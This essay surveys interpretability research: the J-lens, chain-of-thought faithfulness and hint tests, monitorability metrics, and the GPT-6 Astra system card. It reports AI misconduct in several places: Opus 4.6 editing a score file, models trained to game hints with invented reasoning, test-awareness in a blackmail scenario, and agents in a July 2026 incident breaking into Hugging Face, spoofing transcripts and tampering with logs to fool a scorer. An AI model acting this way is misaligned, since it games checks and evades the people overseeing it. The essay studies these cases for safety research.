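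These are good reasons to think that the model usually used the middle concept to reach its answer. But the swaps failed on 30% of the questions even in the larger models, and the failures are hard to interpret. The model may have reached the answer another way, or the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the pattern it really used. In a harder test, the researchers made the same kind of swap, such as France for China, in prompts asking for different facts. The answer matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were barely present in the J-space before the swap.

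### What happens outside the J-space

Some decisions do not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens list about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who read only the list could not have predicted which answers depended on that word.

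In other cases, the model uses information that does not appear in the list. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line, but the list contains no numbers. If the researchers ask for the count, numbers do appear. Replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changes one answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement does not change where the model breaks its lines.

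Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the J-space as a whole. For each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the residual stream across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was likely to say next, because removing those would have affected the output directly. They used three strengths of suppression, which differed in how many layers they covered, and tested the model on fourteen tasks.

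Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly took over the storage of intermediate results.

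A J-lens reading could therefore give Marta evidence against the bank, but it could not clear the bank. If "immigrant" appeared while the model was processing her postcode, and swapping the word changed the refusal to an approval, she would have strong evidence that the concept had influenced the decision. If no such word appeared, the model might still have used her postcode automatically, as it does the length of a line. Scoring a loan file may well be automatic in this way, since shallow classification survived even heavy suppression.

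Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer uses the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to make a model safe. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers can't tell whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

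### Hidden reasons

The J-lens can still reveal considerations that a model's text leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet never threatened blackmail in this test, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. They conclude that Sonnet may have behaved well partly because it recognised that the situation was a test.

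Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests a more mundane explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Suppressing "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and writing that a situation is fictional affects what the model does next. Nanda thinks some real effect probably remains, because the model made no threats in the unaltered test even when it had not mentioned its suspicion. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reasons the model doesn't write down than the spider example, in which the model answered at once.

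### Attempts to repeat the findings

Anthropic invited Nanda's commentary and sent him an early draft of the research, but he and two junior researchers ran their own experiments on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. They built a J-lens from only 25 short prompts and got mixed results. They used the lens to find and change concepts in multilingual tasks, and it also worked on a task involving typing errors. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction.

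Their results for two-step questions were less convincing. Swapping the middle concept changed answers, but swapping the final answer always worked at least as well, so they could not show that the model had used a separate middle step. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and contained pairs such as France and Paris, whose patterns are closely related. They failed altogether to reproduce the arithmetic results and another experiment, on planning rhymes. He says this could be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

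*J-Space* reports a still smaller test, on a Gemma model with 34 layers. When the model was given an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. In later layers, words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. The logit lens didn't pick up "spider" until after layer 26. The test used a single prompt and no swap, so it shows only that the concept was readable.

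Nanda is still convinced that language models have some shared set of patterns for storing intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. That seems fair. The evidence from Claude is extensive, but most of it comes from one company's models and from researchers with unusual access to them.

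### A workspace like the brain's?

Gurnee and colleagues named their findings after global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. According to this theory, specialised systems handle tasks such as vision and movement unconsciously and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these systems.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the findings a landmark because a similar division between flexible and automatic processing appeared in Claude without anyone designing it. They also suggested a test that they use on people. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Suppressing "France" in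 the earlier layers of the J-space had little effect when Claude was asked to name the country, but when it was asked for a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. A single word in the list can therefore have different roles at different depths.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out important differences. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, while a standard language model passes information through its layers only once for each token (some newer designs repeat layers). Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four in human working memory. But many were variations on one theme, and a later analysis found only about six distinct ideas. In the *External commentary*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and his colleagues raise the more basic concern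 that a language model may not contain separate specialised systems. If it doesn't, it is unclear what the workspace would connect.

Researchers can use the J-lens without settling this. Reading the middle step of a calculation requires only that the J-space contains it and that changing it affects the answer. Dehaene and Naccache also think the debate over whether language models merely parrot text can now move beyond behaviour, because researchers can examine how the models represent concepts. This supports Block's psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on internal processing.

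### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better tools would not remove every difficulty, because more than one description may fit the same network. For example, suppose a network answers yes when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Its method could be described as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two descriptions involve different intermediate steps but always lead to the same answer.

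The standard tests of a network's internals may not show which steps it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several different parts of a network, or circuits, could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the activations, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places.

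In Marr's cash register example, an observer who sees only the sums can't tell which algorithm produced them. This problem goes further, because Méloux and colleagues had complete access to the networks and still could not single out one explanation. The networks carried out one definite sequence of arithmetic, but ambiguity arises when someone tries to redescribe it in a few meaningful steps.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict and control a system. An engineer who can reliably change "Austin" to "Sacramento" may not care whether another description would work equally well. But it might matter a great deal to Marta, because if her postcode affects the score through features that fit both "local unemployment" and "ethnic minority", the choice of description could decide whether the bank has discriminated against her. More interventions,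 such as testing files from poor districts with few minority residents, may help, but they are not guaranteed to leave just one description.

Existing methods also leave much of the computation unexplained. Attribution graphs contain error terms for the activity they fail to capture, and because they hold attention fixed, they don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Most of the activity that the J-lens leaves out contributes to the computation, since the model can continue a Spanish passage without relying on the J-space.

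Even a clear reading needs interpretation. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but decided to edit the score file instead, and "realistic" appeared in its J-space as it made that decision. Anthropic takes this as a likely sign that the model intended to make the false data look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, especially as "manipulation" appeared while the model typed the numbers. But "realistic" could also have come from the model assessing what score the system could achieve. Researchers can test whether a pattern affects the model's behaviour, but they have to use their own judgement to choose a word for it.

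### From concepts to beliefs

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. If "default" appears while the model reads Marta's file, it might reflect a prediction that she will default, a memory that she has defaulted before, or an aim of avoiding defaults. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their lens treats the J-space as an unstructured collection of concepts, and that the model may combine them in ways the lens can't detect.

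In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems the way we usually explain people's actions, by their propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting to stay dry, each of which combines an attitude with a proposition that could be true or false. He calls the central challenge "thought logging", which means building a tool that records a system's relevant beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as they change over time.

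For Marta's file, such a log might record that the model believed she had defaulted twice, was 80% confident that she would default again, and had the goal of limiting the bank's losses. This would be much easier to understand than a graph of features. It would also let her challenge the bank more precisely, since a false belief about her past and an unacceptable goal need different corrections.

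Chalmers examines several existing methods and finds that none of them provides this. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that tests the activations for a property, but they have to choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which find features in much the same way as a transcoder, typically reveal concepts rather than whole propositions. A chain of thought contains propositions, but it may not be faithful. Chalmers also considers philosophical theories of what gives an internal state its meaning, for example that a state means what it reliably carries information about. A thought logger would need such a theory, because without one its designers could not tell whether an entry about Marta's ethnicity was correct or whether the model had represented only her postcode.

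## Does a model's written reasoning show how it decided?

A chain of thought looks much like the thought log that Chalmers proposes, and many researchers already treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that researchers regarded chains of thought as a way to interpret the model in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used them, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer. They can add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or they can change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

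### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the test as roughly holding the text constant while changing the cue. If the answer still changes, something outside the text seems to have affected it. Marta's half-page fails the same test because it leaves out her postcode, which was decisive.

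In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some multiple-choice questions included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer or a line of metadata that contained an answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

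Chen and colleagues suspected that the models hardly needed their chains of thought for these questions, so they trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems. They hoped it would rely more on its chain of thought and describe its reasons more fully. The share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

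The results also depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 mentioned strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases, but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. Perhaps a model has to argue against a harmful hint but has nothing to discuss when a helpful one agrees with its own working. R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, though, so those hints did have an effect.

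Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of texts that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The low figures for Claude and R1 therefore do not apply to all reasoning models.

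### The reasoning and the final answer

Many users read only a reasoning model's final answer, not the chain of thought that comes before it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint recommended:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
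| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The gap varied widely between models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained a relevant word, but none of the 819 final answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had the hint mentioned in the reasoning but not in the answer.

These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young's search words included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up for other reasons in a text of several thousand tokens. Final answers are much shorter, so such accidental matches are less likely there. The gap is still large enough to matter to Marta, because if the bank sends her only the final answer, she may not see an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

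More careful detectors also disagree with each other. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three of them to the same texts: a keyword search, a keyword search combined with a language model, and a separate language model as judge. Their faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points overall. On hints that appealed to a professor's authority, some detectors agreed barely more often than chance. Young concludes that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. That conclusion seems too strong, since the disagreement may only show that some detectors are inaccurate. But the disagreement is a good reason not to compare a rate of 25% from one experiment with 60% from another that counted differently.

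### Preferences found in an email

An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine or an email account to carry out tasks, may come across an influence that nobody mentioned in the question. Suppose the bank's model reads a manager's emails while handling Marta's application and learns that he dislikes lending to people from her district. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of situation with FACE-Eval, a set of 5,000 prompts containing signs of a user's preferences.

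One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model either reads a short summary of the user's politics or has to infer them from raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The wording is the same in both places, so any difference in results between them comes from how the information reached the model.

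Gema and colleagues look for more than a mention of the preference. They check whether the chain of thought records a decision to tailor the answer to it. Their main measure of silent influence is

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference, and the text records the decision in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without the text recording it (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

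All 15 models tested recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

About half of the answers took the user's side, but that alone does not prove that the preferences influenced them. Each scenario had versions for two opposing preferences, so a model that ignored both and always took the same side would also match half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm stance when given no preference. Some of the unacknowledged agreement may still be coincidence, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why every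 model recorded the decision less often when the same words appeared in a tool result instead of the message.

### Changing the text

Hint tests examine one influence that the researchers chose in advance. Lanham and colleagues instead tested whether the answer depends on the chain of thought at all. In 2023 experiments on Claude models, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler.

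*CASE* (2026) defines two of these tests. In the filler test, researchers replace all of the model's written reasoning with dots and measure the share of answers that change. In the early-answering test, they split the reasoning into sentences and ask for an answer before the first sentence and again after each one. If the model refuses Marta's loan before reading any of its half-page of reasoning, and again after every sentence, it probably didn't need that reasoning to reach its decision.

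Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that it also varied with size. In one family of models, a model with 13 billion weights relied on its written reasoning more than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion. This is likely because very small models can't make good use of written steps and very large ones can answer many questions without them.

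A low score on these tests may mean only that a question was easy. A model could reach an answer within its layers and then write an accurate account of how it did so, and deleting that account would not change the answer. A high score also does not prove that a text is accurate, because a model can depend on a text that leaves out its real reason for favouring an answer.

### Omission and invention

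Zaman and Srivastava applied both kinds of test to the same reasoning texts. They gave three fairly small models hints that were attributed to a Stanford professor, placed in metadata or given by marking the suggested answer with black squares. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts didn't mention it. But replacing those texts with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% in one. The answers therefore often depended on texts that counted as unfaithful under the hint test.

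The researchers also trained the model to forget one reasoning step, then asked the question again without a chain of thought. A changed answer suggests that the knowledge in that step mattered. For the smallest model, at least half of the failed texts that they could assess contained such a step. This standard is generous because a single step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful.

To support their argument that such texts may be incomplete instead of unfaithful, Zaman and Srivastava had the models write 128 texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. If *c* out of *n* texts mention it, the formula is

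faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. If two out of ten texts mention the hint, the chance is 20% for one text but about 78% for five. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at 16 texts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra texts made little difference.

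This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each text had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it, so a steep rise shows only that the model occasionally mentions the hint. It doesn't show that the other texts are accurate summaries with something left out. Marta also receives only one text, so it doesn't help her that the model might have mentioned her postcode in another.

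Their better evidence comes from mixing and matching questions and texts. They collected the text that a model wrote with a hint and the text it wrote without one, then paired each with either version of the question. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original text) − *p*(original question, original text)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted text) − *p*(original question, original text).

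Suppose *p* is 0.1 with the original question and text. If adding the hint to the question without changing the text raises *p* to 0.4, the direct effect is 0.3. If *p* is 0.3 with the original question and the text written under the hint, the indirect effect is 0.2. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the texts didn't mention the hint. The texts therefore helped to produce the answer and didn't just justify one the model had already reached. The result also shows that Turpin's test did not fully hold the text constant, since a cue can change the reasoning without appearing in it.

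A model's written reasoning can also replace the real reason with an invented one. Anthropic trained models to game a test by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that a hint recommended. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the question asks what increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

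That explanation seems worse than incomplete, since its stated reasons are bad and it omits the main reason for the answer. But in the hint test, an accurate but partial account and an invented one count as the same failure.

Zaman and Srivastava's own program for detecting mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of all the texts that did. They repeated the filler and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on another.

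Some researchers argue that models notice hints and choose not to report them. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that 11 models mentioned planted hints in only 20.7% of trials, but said they had noticed them in 99.4% when asked afterwards. The lower figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect on the answer, so there may have been nothing important to report. The follow-up question was leading, which may have inflated the higher figure. In another experiment, models instructed to look for hints and report them reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

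### Thoughts too long to leave unwritten

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be useful without being a complete account of how the model decided. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. Researchers call this monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

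METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises an experiment in which METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. METR therefore suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad for working things out instead of a story about how the model reasoned. A student who finds a note with the letter C on it can copy the answer without writing anything else, but she will probably need some paper to decipher a note in code.

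This fits the evidence from hint tests surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues concede that their questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* makes the same objection, arguing that a model can follow an easy hint within a single run of the network but would have to write down a long plan to deceive its developers. (Newer models may be able to do more of this work without writing it down.)

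METR's result is less reassuring about simple biases. These require no planning, so written reasoning is probably worse at revealing them than at revealing an elaborate scheme. The model can treat Marta's postcode as a bad sign without mentioning it. Gema and colleagues also tested two automated monitors on their transcripts and found that both tended to do worse where silent adoption was more common.

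### Which steps matter?

Even if an answer depends on a chain of thought, much of the text may have had no influence on it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the contribution of each step. They stop the text just before a step, let the model continue 50 times and count how often it reaches its original final answer. They then do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

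advantage = chance of the answer after the step − chance of the answer before it.

If 26 of 50 continuations started before a step reach the answer, and 47 of 50 started after it do, the step's advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

In one example, a model working through a long geometry solution wonders whether it set up the problem incorrectly, and later whether the error lies in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important, but the earlier one had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the later one led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

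Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of the steps in their smallest model's mathematical solutions qualified. Other language models were poor at finding these steps from the text alone. After special training, they reached about half the best possible score on solutions with wrong answers. They reached only 10–20% of it on solutions with right answers, perhaps because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that solved the problem.

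In a hint test using moral dilemmas, 58% of the model's reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step when there was no hint. When a hint recommended a verdict, only 15% did. The others usually had none because the verdict was almost certain before the model wrote anything. Such a text may be sensible throughout and still have had little effect on the decision.

However, a step with no advantage may still be necessary. When a model works through a simple logical formula, it may do the same calculation however it continues, so any one version of that step leaves the chances unchanged. Influence can also build up gradually over steps that are each too small to count. Most of the experiments used small models and mathematical problems, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial model assessing loans.

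Boppana and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside the network in *Reasoning Theater* (2026). As Young describes it, they used probes on the activations to detect which answer a model favoured as it wrote. Models often settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that had little further effect on the decision. The beginning of such a text may show how the model decided, while the rest is a post-hoc explanation. Readers can't easily tell from the text alone where the explanation starts.

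In a 2025 article cited by Du and colleagues, Levy and colleagues propose treating a model's written reasoning as a stored state of its computation, much like the external memory that Pan and colleagues describe. On this view, a sentence may function differently for the model than a human reader would expect. In an extreme case that Young cites, researchers showed that language models can hide information in a chain of thought that looks ordinary to a person.

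Levy's view resembles METR's idea of a scratchpad but supports a more cautious conclusion. A student's scrap paper may show that she was decoding a message without showing what each mark meant to her. Similarly, researchers may have to examine a model's activations as well as its written reasoning to learn how the model uses that reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) found that tracing information through a model's internal states detected unfaithful reasoning better than reading the text alone.

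### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

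Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their conclusion that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored the test worked. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This helps to explain their interest in the scorer, since knowing what it checked would have been more useful to them than the solutions.

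Either motive could have led to the same break-in, so the break-in alone might not have revealed which one the agents had. The difference matters to a developer because locking away the solutions would not stop an agent that was trying to fool the scorer.

In a post that The Code republished, one of the investigators says they gained a fairly good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned about subjects such as helping other agents, deception, and whether their own behaviour was unwanted. Individual texts could also be revealing. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

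The incident suited this kind of investigation. The scheme took days and involved hundreds of agents, so it needed a lot of written planning, and METR would expect chains of thought to be informative in such cases. The investigators could also check many agents' texts for the same motive, so their conclusion didn't depend on any one text being complete.

But noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. A spoofed transcript is a different problem from a chain of thought that leaves out a hint, and closer reading may not expose it. OpenAI also set the investigators' access terms, which another commenter on the report criticised as extremely restrictive.

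An agent's text can show that it was trying to fool a scorer, but finding out why it learned to do so would require evidence about its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate how training and deployment produce the motives behind serious incidents.

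## How much reasoning do newer models leave unwritten?

METR's contrast between simple hints and long plans depends on how much a model can work out in a single run of its network, without writing out its reasoning. Recent models can work out considerably more this way than earlier ones.

### Why a model has to write

In some calculations, each step needs the result of the step before. One example is squaring a number, dividing by 77 and keeping the remainder, then repeating the process with that remainder. Starting from 5, this gives 25, 9, 4 and 16. If the divisor is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to skip ahead without first finding its factors, so getting the thousandth result means working out the 999 before it.

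Suppose a language model has 100 layers and each layer can do one of these steps. A single run of the network can then do at most 100 of them. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can use only results from earlier layers, even when it uses information from earlier tokens. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down. If each result fits into one token, the model could write its hundredth result, start the next run from there and reach the thousandth result in ten runs.

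Theorists have proved more general versions of this point for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer's abilities depend on how many tokens it can write before answering. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any process with a fixed number of possible states, which transformers probably can't do in general without writing intermediate tokens. If it grows as some power of the length, the model can solve every problem an ordinary computer can in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a manageable problem.

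In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any calculation made of *T* simple logical operations if it writes *T* intermediate tokens. When they trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, writing the intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers.

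These theorems are about questions of ever-increasing length, so we can't use them to work out how much a particular model must write about a particular loan. A model can also save steps by working on several things at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. A simple bias, such as one against Marta's postcode, probably takes so few steps that a model needn't write any of them down.

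### Running the same layers again

Developers can increase the number of steps without adding layers. In a design called recurrent depth, a model passes its internal state through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them 8 times. The other 60 run once, so the model gets

60 + 40 × 8 = 380 steps per token.

The recurrent model has no more weights than before, but it needs almost four times as much computation for each token. The ordinary model would need three runs to do a calculation with 300 dependent steps and would write down two intermediate results, while the recurrent model could finish the calculation before writing anything.

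The state that passes from one repetition to the next is also much harder to read than text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most about 17 bits, usually as a recognisable word or part of a word. The state consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and researchers would need a tool such as the Jacobian lens to read any of it.

### Measuring monitorability

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They recommended reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, although some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also warned that the ability to monitor this reasoning "may be fragile" and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

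That December, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations for tracking it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor, itself a language model, that reads a record of another model's work and answers a question about it. There are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
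- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the runs in which a model cheated and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0.

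Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than those that were given only actions and final answers. They also did better when the chain of thought was longer. The results were poor on one test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI then looked at how monitorability changed over two large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were not much evidence and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

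Model size seemed to matter more. OpenAI trained a family of models, using about a hundred times as much computation in initial training for the largest as for the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computation to answer and could be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this extra computation and lost ability the "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern.

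### Control over the reasoning text

Monitoring also depends on models not tailoring their reasoning to whoever might read it. Researchers test for this by measuring controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case. A model that can't follow these harmless instructions is probably also bad at disguising its reasoning.

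In March 2026, models were very bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR". The model used the word, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. Most tested models followed fewer than 10% of such instructions in their reasoning, compared with 38% to 69% in their final answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was about 10,000 characters long. Reinforcement learning also reduced this control more than tenfold, which suggested that ordinary training was making the text more trustworthy in this respect.

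### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety report for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference between the models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

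In other tests, a difference remained. Astra's answers to health questions shifted with a patient's opinion, but the reasons it wrote looked independent of that opinion. In an impossible coding task, Sol openly described its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modular code. OpenAI says this wording was not necessarily meant to obscure anything.

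Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints or opinions that had influenced them. But monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, so the improvement in the answers did not make up for the loss in the reasoning.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off. Astra could do many more tasks this way than earlier models could, including some where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not put its working in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of task Astra could handle without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, had grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to customers, but the result shows that Astra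 depends much less on written reasoning than earlier models did.

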